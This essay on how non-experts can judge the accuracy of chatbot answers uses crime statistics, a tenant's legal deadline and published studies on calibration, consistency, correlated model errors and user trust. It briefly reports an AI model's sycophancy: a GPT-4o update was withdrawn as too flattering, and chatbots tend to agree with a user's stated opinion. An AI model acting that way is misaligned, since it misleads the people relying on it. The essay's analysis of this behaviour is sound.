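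ChatGPT's first answer was 5.0%, 0.1%, −0.9% and −0.4%. Only the first two figures were wrong, and they were for the two quarters the ONS had revised since 2018. At least two ONS pages still showed different figures for what looked like the same measure, and a House of Lords page showed others. ChatGPT may therefore have accurately reproduced figures from an out-of-date official page. A reporter who followed a link to that page would have found the same wrong figures.

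The International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran a larger test, which Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, published in March 2026. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same request 25 times:

| How they asked | Requests | Correct |
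|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

These are poor results for a simple request, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Each table should contain 56 figures, one for each of seven countries in each of eight years. Since 34% of ten tables would be 3.4 tables, the IMF must have given credit for parts of a table, perhaps for single figures or single countries. The IMF's summary doesn't include the scoring rule or the version of ChatGPT, so we can't infer from these results how a current model would do.

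Surprisingly, ChatGPT did worst when given the publication, possibly because all five requests were in one conversation, where a misreading of the first table could have carried over into the next four. With so few attempts, the difference between 17% and 14% means little. The safer conclusion is that loading the document did not solve the problem.

The errors were also hard to spot. Tebrake and colleagues write that general chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In an example from the slides *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a chatbot gave a country's government debt as 117.1% of its economy. The IMF's figures were 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, which subtracts certain assets the government holds. Anyone who knew roughly how indebted the country was would have found the chatbot's answer plausible.

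Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, found a similar weakness in models' answers about public education and employment data. The models usually explained terms well and could describe broadly where to find data. Their answers were much worse when a question called for a specific number, such as enrolment at one school, and worse still when the task required code.

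Even a correctly copied number may appear without the notes that explain it. The OECD warns that the period it covers, a footnote about a revision or the name of the agency that produced it may not reach the user. The structure of the source also affects accuracy. In a 2024 study that the OECD cites, accuracy in finding answers was 90.7% with well-structured policy text and 85.6% with a less structured collection. Police forces often publish figures as PDFs or dashboards, which are easier for people to read than for software.

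### Querying a database

The IMF proposes using the model to interpret the question but not to produce the number. Its system, StatGPT, turns a request in ordinary language into a structured query, sends the query to an official database and returns the published figure. For a crime question, the query might select all robberies that one police department recorded between January and December 2025. The database counts them, so the model does not have to generate a plausible total.

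Tebrake and colleagues say this approach returns the exact published figure every time. Even if it does, the user can still get the wrong figure, because the model has to choose what to retrieve. In his slides, Tebrake lists 20 places someone might look for growth and inflation data, and 11 measures that might be relevant. In Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Verhulst and Zable point out that poor labelling can lead a system to the wrong series, unit or period. It might treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find. "Violent crime" is just as easy to misread, and a wrong query still returns a genuine figure and its source.

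The Market Research Society's report welcomed StatGPT in principle, but its two writers had seen only demonstrations. In 2025 the system was not connected to the UK databases they wanted to use.

Some questions have no published figure, so the model must also write code that calculates one. Dotter and Shao (2026), of the research company Mathematica, gave models 35 tasks based on individual records from a large US census survey in *Trusting your LLM*. The models either had to answer by reasoning alone or could run code on the data. The researchers used the first version mainly to check whether the models had memorised the answers, and without the data the models made large errors, as one would expect.

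The models did much better with code. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92% depending on the model. ChatGPT 5.1 got every question about cause and effect right but made mistakes in estimating population figures. Unclear labels in the data made all the models less accurate.

One likely source of error is survey weights, which correct for interviewing some groups more heavily than others. Imagine a survey of 100 people in a city of 900,000 and 100 in a rural area of 100,000. Ten of the city residents and two of the rural ones have been victims of crime. Dividing 12 victims by 200 people gives 6%. But the city holds nine-tenths of the population, so the correct estimate is:

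0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

Code that omits the survey weights runs without an error message and produces a believable answer. The US National Crime Victimization Survey also uses weights, so a language model that analyses its records could make the same mistake.

Even a correct query will return whatever errors are in the database. In *On AI and Analyzing Crime Data* (2026), Asher investigates a website that republishes FBI data and listed 486 murders in 2017 for Roodhouse, an Illinois town of about 1,500 people. The FBI's own public websites did not show them. Asher isn't a programmer, so he gave Claude the FBI's raw file and a scanned 1990 manual that explained its layout. Claude turned the file into a spreadsheet, which also showed the 486 murders, all recorded in November.

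The 486 murders recorded for Roodhouse in 2017 would have killed nearly a third of the town. Asher knew that the figure had to be a mistake, and by comparing it with the raw file he found that the website had not introduced the error. He could not establish whether the FBI had removed the figure before estimating the national total, though he guessed that it had not. Even a correct query for the highest murder rate of 2017 might well return Roodhouse. A user would notice 486 murders in such a small town, but would probably not notice if a medium-sized city with 38 murders were listed as having 48.

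### A crime-data assistant

In 2026 Asher applied the same idea to crime. His assistant, at NIBRSAI.com, uses Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku to turn questions into queries over FBI data, and returns tables and charts. The data include more than a billion rows from NIBRS, detailed homicide reports since 1976 and some police figures from as early as 1930. They also include recent monthly counts from the Real-Time Crime Index, a project that Asher works on. A user can ask for murders in Los Angeles and New York since 1980 without finding and combining several spreadsheets.

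At first, users had to choose a data source before asking a question. This suited Asher, who usually knows which one he wants. But many users didn't know the difference between NIBRS and the homicide reports, and he saw from hundreds of real questions how often that caused trouble. Some people picked an unsuitable source or worded a question in a way that the model misinterpreted. The model also did not always turn a reasonable question into the right query. Asher concluded that he had given both users and the model too much freedom.

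About two months after the launch, he described a redesigned version that starts with the question instead. Before the model writes a query, the site settles the details that could change the answer. For monthly carjackings in Memphis since 2021, these are:

- the source, which is NIBRS because the older totals don't identify carjackings
- the place, which is Memphis, Tennessee, and its police department
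- the offence, which is robbery with a stolen vehicle
- the period, which starts in 2021
- the unit, which is incidents

The user has to choose a place if the name is ambiguous, and can pick a source if two could answer the question. The FBI doesn't track shootings, so someone who asks about them gets help finding something it does track. These steps take a few extra seconds, but they let the user make choices that the model might previously have made without telling her.

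It doesn't prevent every misreading. One regular user noticed that "violent crimes by year" returns a count of incidents, while adding "by offender age" returns a count of offenders. The two totals won't match, because an incident can have several offenders. He understood the difference but thought he would otherwise have struggled to reconcile the totals.

Asher believes the new version guesses less and gives better answers, though he acknowledges it still has bugs. He may be right, since the changes address the failures he saw. But this is a developer's account of his own product, and the summary of improvements he published came from Codex, an AI coding tool that had helped him make them. He has not published an error rate. To measure one, somebody would need to give both versions the same questions, written by people who don't know the data, and compare the results with answers an expert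 worked out separately.

Asher designed the assistant to retrieve data, not to analyse them. He writes that he trusts AI to retrieve figures even from complicated datasets, but adds, "I don't trust AI to explain what it all means." If a user asks why murder is falling, the assistant gives a noncommittal reply. Asher doesn't want it to describe places as "safer" or "more dangerous" either, because those words have no clear definition.

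For a user who can't check the answer, it is sensible to draw the line between retrieving figures and explaining them. Someone can check a retrieved figure against a table, but not an explanation of why murders fell. The line is less sharp than it sounds, though, because choosing a source and a definition already involves some interpretation. An assistant that reports the FBI's rise of 4.9% and one that reports the survey's 42% have both only retrieved data, but they will give users very different ideas of what happened in 2022.

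### An answer the reporter can check in a minute

The reporter can rely on a chatbot to explain most terms and suggest where official figures are, since she will soon find out if the link is useless. She can rely on a figure once she has matched it to the official table. To do that quickly, she needs an answer that identifies the table. "There were 1,256,671 violent crimes in 2022" doesn't. This version does:

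US police agencies recorded an estimated 1,256,671 murders, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults in 2022, according to national figures the FBI released in September 2024. The total includes estimates for agencies that did not report.

It gives the source, so she won't look in the victim survey, and the definition, so she can see that simple assault is excluded. From the coverage, she can tell why adding up individual agencies would produce a different total, and the release date identifies which of the two 2022 figures this is. A chatbot can get any of these details wrong too, so she still has to open the table, but with a link she could find the number faster than she could ask for it again.

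To compare two years, she should take both figures from the same release, preferably the newest. For a single city, she should also check that its police reported all 12 months in both years. For a ranking of cities, she would have to check this for every city listed and search for figures like Roodhouse's, so she should not print a chatbot's list of the most dangerous places on deadline.

Carjacking figures are harder to check because there may be no published table to compare with the answer. She can ask the chatbot what rule it used, such as counting robberies in which someone stole a vehicle, and then ask the police department how many carjackings it counted and whether it uses the same rule. If the department doesn't answer before her deadline, she can still print the city's robbery total from the official table and report carjackings later.

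## What a user can judge without knowing the subject

The reporter can check a figure against a table, but the tenant and the council officer often have nothing as easy to check against. They may still be able to judge the adviser rather than the answer, as people do when they choose a surgeon or a mechanic.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the novice can assess either the issue or the experts. Goldman chose to assess the experts, because a novice who could settle the issue would hardly need them.

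Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if the novice can't tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if she can. The tenant can check the date on her notice, so that is exoteric, but she can't tell whether a landlord who sleeps in the basement three nights a week "lives" in the building, so that is esoteric. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her, and each has a rough counterpart when the adviser is a language model.

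| Evidence about a human expert | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| The expert's arguments | Explanations, stated confidence and links |
| Agreement from other experts | The same answer from repeated attempts or other models |
| Appraisal by third parties | Independent tests, or a professional's approval |
| Interests and biases | The developer's interests, and a tendency to agree with the user |
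| Track record | Results on earlier questions |

The checks a user can make without knowing the subject are often weaker for language models than for human experts. For example, a second expert has usually had a different education and career from the first, but a second answer may come from the same model.

### How sure the model claims to be

Most chatbots will give a percentage if a user asks how sure they are. The percentage is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Researchers often measure this by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the average, weighted by the number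 of answers, is:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. The tenant could still use that figure. It is below the 77.7% she needs before acting on advice about Friday's deadline, so she would know not to act on the model's answer.

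In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) ran a small test of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on 50 graduate-level science questions. The model rated its confidence ten times for each question, and Ding averaged the ratings, but only 39 questions had usable ratings. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 32 points. Confidence was only weakly correlated with correct answers (0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and even that correlation could be due to chance.

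This is one small test of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Confidence scores can be informative, as they were for the police-stop model that Abrams and Choi trained and tested on thousands of lawyers' judgments. The tenant has no comparable evidence that "90% sure" is reliable in an answer about eviction law, so she shouldn't use that number as p in the formula.

### Asking the same model again

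A user can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match. A model chooses its words partly at random, so when it is guessing, its answers often vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a refinement in *Nature* called semantic entropy. It groups answers by meaning, so that "14 days" and "two weeks" count as the same answer, then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is:

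−Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the tenant asks the model ten times how long she has to reply to the court. If five answers mean 14 days, three mean seven and two mean 28, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. If all ten mean 14 days, the entropy is zero, even if the right answer is seven.

Ding's main study shows how often a consistent answer can be wrong. It used 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course, who asked models each question 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of them. It was wrong in 52% of all cases, so its consistency did little to help a user judge whether an answer was right.

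Consistency was more useful with GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was wrong 42% of the time overall, but 28% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of the questions, with ten attempts each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the less powerful Claude Sonnet 4.6.

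These error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the test questions were very hard and a few of the official answers may be wrong. Asking again can't expose an error that the model makes consistently, and many of the errors were of this kind. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who tried them, usually two or three people per question.

Some of the consistency came from the order of the multiple-choice options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. The tenant's question has no lettered options, but she would probably still learn more by rewording it in a new conversation than by repeating it word for word.

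Differing answers are more useful to her. If three attempts give deadlines of seven, 14 and 28 days, she knows to ring the court.

### Explanations and polished answers

Goldman describes two ways an expert's argument can help a novice. The novice may be able to follow the argument and see that the conclusion is right. If not, she may still learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other can't. Goldman is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

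Polish is an even weaker sign in a language model, since nearly every answer has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models' written answers for relevance (how directly they addressed the question) and correctness (how well they matched an expert's answer). Qwen2.5 72B scored highest for relevance, at 0.82 out of 1, but fourth-lowest for correctness, at 0.34. Models with more relevant answers tended to have less correct ones. With only 15 models, that pattern could be chance, but there was no sign that the models with the most relevant answers knew the most law.

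Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people who can't check an answer. Their participants had finished high school and were split into five groups of 25, each shown a different kind of explanation. Each participant judged eight DeepSeek-R1 answers, four of them wrong, to physics, chemistry and maths problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

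| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the model's full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments for and against. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about two. These figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning and the one-sided case were persuasive without being informative. With so few people in each group, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

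More important for the tenant, even 60.4% is not far above the 50% that coin tosses would achieve. Asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer is still sensible, because the reply may include a fact she can check, such as where the landlord lives. But the same model writes both sides, unlike in the debate Goldman had in mind, so both will omit any exception the model hasn't learned.

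### Links to sources

A link can lead to independent evidence, but only if the user opens it. When Manrique and colleagues tested models without web access, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. A chatbot with search should invent fewer, but it may still cite sources that don't support its claims.

Without knowing any law, the tenant can see whether a linked page belongs to a court or a letting agent, which country it covers, when it was last updated and whether it contains the sentence the chatbot quoted. She can discard a page that fails any of these checks, but if it passes them all, she still has to find out whether the rule covers her tenancy.

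The number of links means little, because five pages may all repeat one mistaken article.

### When two models agree

Engineers have long used agreement to guard against faulty software. Samani and Atkeson describe systems that run several versions of a program and use the majority result, so one faulty version is outvoted. This works best when the versions fail at different times.

Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time, and that when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and is otherwise right. (The 60% is an assumption.) Over 1,000 questions, each makes 100 mistakes, of which they share 60. On another 80 questions, one is right and the other wrong. They are both right on the remaining 860. They therefore agree on 920 questions, and the chance that an agreed answer is right is:

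860/920 ≈ 93.5%

A second chatbot's agreement raises the tenant's confidence by only 3.5 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, agreement would raise it to at least 98.8%.

Goldman explains why with a formula from probability theory. When a second expert agrees with the first, the odds that they are right become:

previous odds × (chance of agreement if the first is right)/(chance of agreement if the first is wrong)

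The odds that one chatbot's answer is right are 9 to 1. A second chatbot agrees with 95.6% of the first one's right answers (860 of 900) and 60% of its wrong ones. When the two agree, the odds rise to 9 × 0.956/0.6, or about 14.3 to 1, which is a 93.5% chance of being right. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They agree with him equally often whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two agreement rates is 1, and even a thousand followers add no evidence.

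In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. The dispute matters less for two chatbots if researchers can measure how often both chatbots make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Unlike the 60% in the example, this figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. On questions that at least one of the two got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time.

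Together these figures imply that when at least one model was wrong, both were wrong in about 40% of cases (0.24/0.60). For two models that are each right 90% of the time, one would then repeat about 34% of the other's mistakes. More accurate models shared more of their errors. The regression that Kim and colleagues report suggests a figure of about 45% for a pair that is well above average in accuracy. If s is the share of mistakes that the second model repeats, the chance that an agreed answer is right is:

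(0.8 + 0.1s)/(0.8 + 0.2s)

| Share of mistakes repeated | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 34% (average pair) | 96.1% |
| 45% (more accurate pair) | 94.9% |
| 60% (the example) | 93.5% |
| All | 90% |

These figures are rough conversions from multiple-choice tests of older models. Written answers can be wrong in more ways, so two models may give the same wrong answer less often. But if more accurate models share more of their mistakes, today's models may share more than the older ones did.

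Choosing chatbots from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about two percentage points after accounting for accuracy. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Ding found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 science questions that both got wrong.

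Asking more models has the same problem. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, the strongest of which date from late 2025 and 2026, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

In Manrique and colleagues' test of 15 models, a majority vote was more accurate than 11 of them. The average model was right on only about 75% of the questions, so the vote would have helped someone choosing a model at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best.

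Disagreement is more informative than agreement. The two chatbots in the example disagree on 80 questions and each is right on half of them, so when they disagree, the chance that the first one is right drops from 90% to 50%. For Friday's deadline, the tenant needs a 77.7% chance that the answer is right, so she can act if the chatbots agree but should look harder for an adviser if they don't. For the rent deduction, she needs 97.1%, and agreement is enough only if the second chatbot repeats less than about a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

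Developers can also check an answer with a second model that doesn't write its own. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposes having the second model read the first model's answer and measuring how low a probability it assigns to the words. The aim is to catch errors that the first model makes with high confidence, which its own uncertainty doesn't reveal. The method would probably still miss a mistake that both models share.

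### When the chatbot agrees with the user

Human experts may have reasons to favour one answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's developer also has a commercial interest in pleasing users, and training that rewards replies people like can also reward replies that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

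A chatbot that adopts the user's opinion resembles one of the guru's followers, with the user as the guru. Suppose the tenant asks, "This notice is invalid, isn't it?", and there is a 50% chance that she is right. Suppose also that the chatbot agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement then raises her chance of being right only to:

0.95/(0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

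If she had asked neutrally whether the notice was valid, and the chatbot was right 90% of the time for valid and invalid notices alike, an answer of "invalid" would have raised the probability that it was invalid to 90%. (These figures are made up.) The wording of her question can therefore make the same model's answer much less informative.

If the chatbot contradicts her, she should take that more seriously. On the same figures, it contradicts her 5% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, so a contradiction lowers her chance of being right to about 14%.

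The simplest precaution is to leave her opinion out of the question. She can also start a new conversation, give exactly the same facts and ask as if she were the landlord. If each side gets the answer it would like, she should rely on neither. She also shouldn't rely on an answer she got by arguing with the chatbot until it agreed, because her objections may only have shown it which answer she wanted.

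A user will find it harder to remove a mistaken fact from her question, like the wrong Isa allowance in the Which? test, because she doesn't know it is mistaken.

### Test scores as a track record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, although judging that record seems to require knowing the right answers. He answers that a statement only experts can assess now ("esoteric") may later become one that novices can check ("exoteric"). Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about eclipses, people who could never do the calculation can still recognize the astronomer's expertise.

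The tenant has only one dispute, so she depends on other people's tests to judge a chatbot's track record. Goldman's novice can expect an astronomer to retain her knowledge from one day to the next, but a developer may replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. The tenant should therefore check which version of the chatbot was tested, and when, before she considers the score.

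A test score is more useful for choosing a model than for estimating its chance of being right. In Manrique and colleagues' test, the models ranked in nearly the same order on multiple-choice questions as on written answers, with a correlation of 0.94. But the best multiple-choice score was 0.905, while no model scored above 0.451 for the correctness of its written answers.

The score mainly measures how closely an answer's factual claims match those in an expert's reference answer, so an answer loses marks for leaving things out or adding claims. The result therefore doesn't mean 55% of GPT-5.4's written answers were wrong. Still, a user who took 90.5% as the chance that a written paragraph was entirely right would be badly misled.

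Scores for individual subjects can help a little. The models averaged 81% on multiple-choice questions about labour law but 71% on procedural law, which covers things like how to bring a case. If the same were true where the tenant lives, she would have more reason to doubt an answer about how to reply to the court than one about her rights at work.

### What twenty clean checks can establish

A user can also build a small track record by checking some of the claims in a long answer. Suppose the officer asks a chatbot for a long report on flood research, picks 20 of its claims at random, checks them and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be fairly high. If a share e of the claims were wrong, the chance of picking 20 right ones would be:

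(1 − e)²⁰

This falls to 5% when e is about 14%. So after 20 clean checks, he can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of the claims are wrong, though the best guess is much lower. He would need 59 clean checks to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The limit is lower if the checks cover much of the answer. If the reporter checks a random 20 of the 40 figures in her draft and finds no mistakes, the other 20 could still include four wrong figures, because such a check would miss all four about 5% of the time.

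The calculation only works if the claims to check are chosen at random. People tend to check whatever is easiest, such as titles, dates and names. Suppose the officer's report contains 1,000 claims. 600 are easy to check, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 400 concern what the studies found, and 25% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10.6%. If he checks 20 easy claims, he has about an 82% chance of finding no errors. If he checks 20 random ones, the chance is only about 11%.

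To choose at random, he can number the claims and use a random-number generator. If he draws one he can't check, he shouldn't swap it for an easier one. If he can check only 12 of the 20 and all 12 are right, the limit rises to about 22% and applies only to the kind of claim he can check. He could ask a hydrologist to check the other eight.

An error in an easy claim is some evidence that the rest of the answer is unreliable. If the chatbot gets a paper's title wrong, the user has good reason to doubt its account of the findings, but a correct title is little evidence that the account is right.

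### Borrowing someone else's check

In Goldman's account, a novice who can't assess an expert directly can look at credentials, which show that other experts were satisfied with that person's training. Similarly, a tenant can rely on someone who has checked a language model's answer or tested the tool, but she needs to know what the check covered.

If a solicitor approves a letter that a chatbot drafted for a tenant, the tenant is relying mostly on the solicitor. He can ask about her circumstances, and she may be able to claim compensation if his advice is negligent. But his approval covers only what he agreed to look at and the facts she gave him. If she asks him to approve only the wording of a letter about repairs, he may not see the eviction notice she has also received.

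Liability also gives a professional a reason to check, but it may not be enough. In the rent example, the adviser's £30 check was worth making because a mistake would cost £10,000. If a mistake would cost the solicitor only £500 in lost business, the same check would save him about £24 on average, less than it costs. Feldman was answerable for his brief in *Flycatcher* but didn't read the cases, and it was his client who lost. The tenant can reasonably ask her solicitor whether he looked up the rule himself.

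A publisher's test of its own tool may show how often one version was right on a set of questions, but nobody has checked the answer the tenant received. The publisher also decides what counts as an error, and may count only invented citations.

Who does the grading also matters. Publishers may use another language model because it is cheap, but Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In their test, the grader treated its own answers as correct, so it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A grader with a reliable answer key should do better. Manrique and colleagues gave their automatic graders answers approved by legal experts, and had experts score a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. The experts ranked the models in much the same order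 as the automatic graders did.

Three legal specialists reviewed the Colombian questions but missed an option in one question that read "thirty percent (10%)".

A publisher that agrees to compensate users for errors gives stronger assurance than one that only publishes a score, because it loses money if the score is too generous. The tenant would have to read the terms to see which errors qualify and how much the publisher would pay. But a volunteer on a housing charity's advice line may also know exactly what is wrong with her notice, even if the volunteer accepts no liability for mistakes.

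## How people decide whether to trust an answer

Few people check a random sample of the claims in a chatbot's answer. People seem more careful in surveys about how they decide whether to believe an answer than in most experiments where researchers watch them decide.

### What people say about checking

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a qualitative study from December 2025, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said it depended on the consequences of a mistake. One participant reported trusting an answer 100% if it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% if it had to be right. This participant needs less certainty to use an answer when a mistake is acceptable, though the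 answer is no more likely to be true.

The study also cites two larger surveys with less reassuring results. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and one by EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. The questions differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who checks selectively could truthfully report sometimes relying on unchecked output.

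Self-reports may still overstate checking. People know they ought to check, and they may remember the times they looked something up better than the times they accepted an answer. They can also use "verifying" to mean rereading an answer and finding it plausible, and several participants said they relied on intuition. Some who said they always verified answers also admitted relying uncritically on the model's summaries.

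People also can't report errors they never noticed. About two-thirds of the participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of that group recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a method that would miss well-written errors.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of good judgement. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a car using either a language model or ordinary search. Those who used the model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

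### How many people open the links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from August 2024 in which 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot. (This is a different Kim from the one who measured models' shared errors.) The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, both using GPT-4o, and made half of them wrong. Four of the answers came with three links each.

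Of the 308 participants, 189 (61%) never opened a link, and only 45 (15%) opened at least one every time they could. The people in the survey may still not have been exaggerating. The participants here were different people, and they had little to lose by being wrong about whether lungs or skin contain more water, so most people would sensibly skip the check.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate. Participants who left the links closed gave the right answer 24% of the time. The difference may not be due entirely to opening links, because participants chose when to open them.

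### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
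| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without help, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

An explanation alone raised participants' agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by nearly five. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. When participants got both an explanation and links, as is common in chatbots with search, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they got neither.

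Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. In written comments, 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. Theta's answers without links were right half the time, so anyone following that rule would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones.

Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. They still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers. One of the three explanations claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. The researchers did not vary the contradictions experimentally, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

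An explanation without contradictions is weak evidence that the answer is right. All 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong answers. A reader who rejected only the three answers whose explanations had contradictions would accept the other 21, of which 12, or 57%, would be right.

In an earlier study, the same researchers watched 16 people question ChatGPT itself. In a second round, participants could ask follow-up questions, such as why the answer might be wrong. They changed their answers on only three of 47 tasks, but became more confident on 19 and less confident on eight. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence when a model makes the same error consistently.

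### What a longer explanation adds

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but its ordinary prose may not convey this to the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now out of date.

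In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. The results were about 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't. But the extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference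 that could easily be chance.

People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model claimed to be sure. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that words its confidence accurately, by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal probabilities. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

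Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could better recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time. The tenant might benefit more from an honest "I am not sure" than the participants did, because she could ring an adviser instead of choosing another answer herself.

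### Explanations that feel helpful

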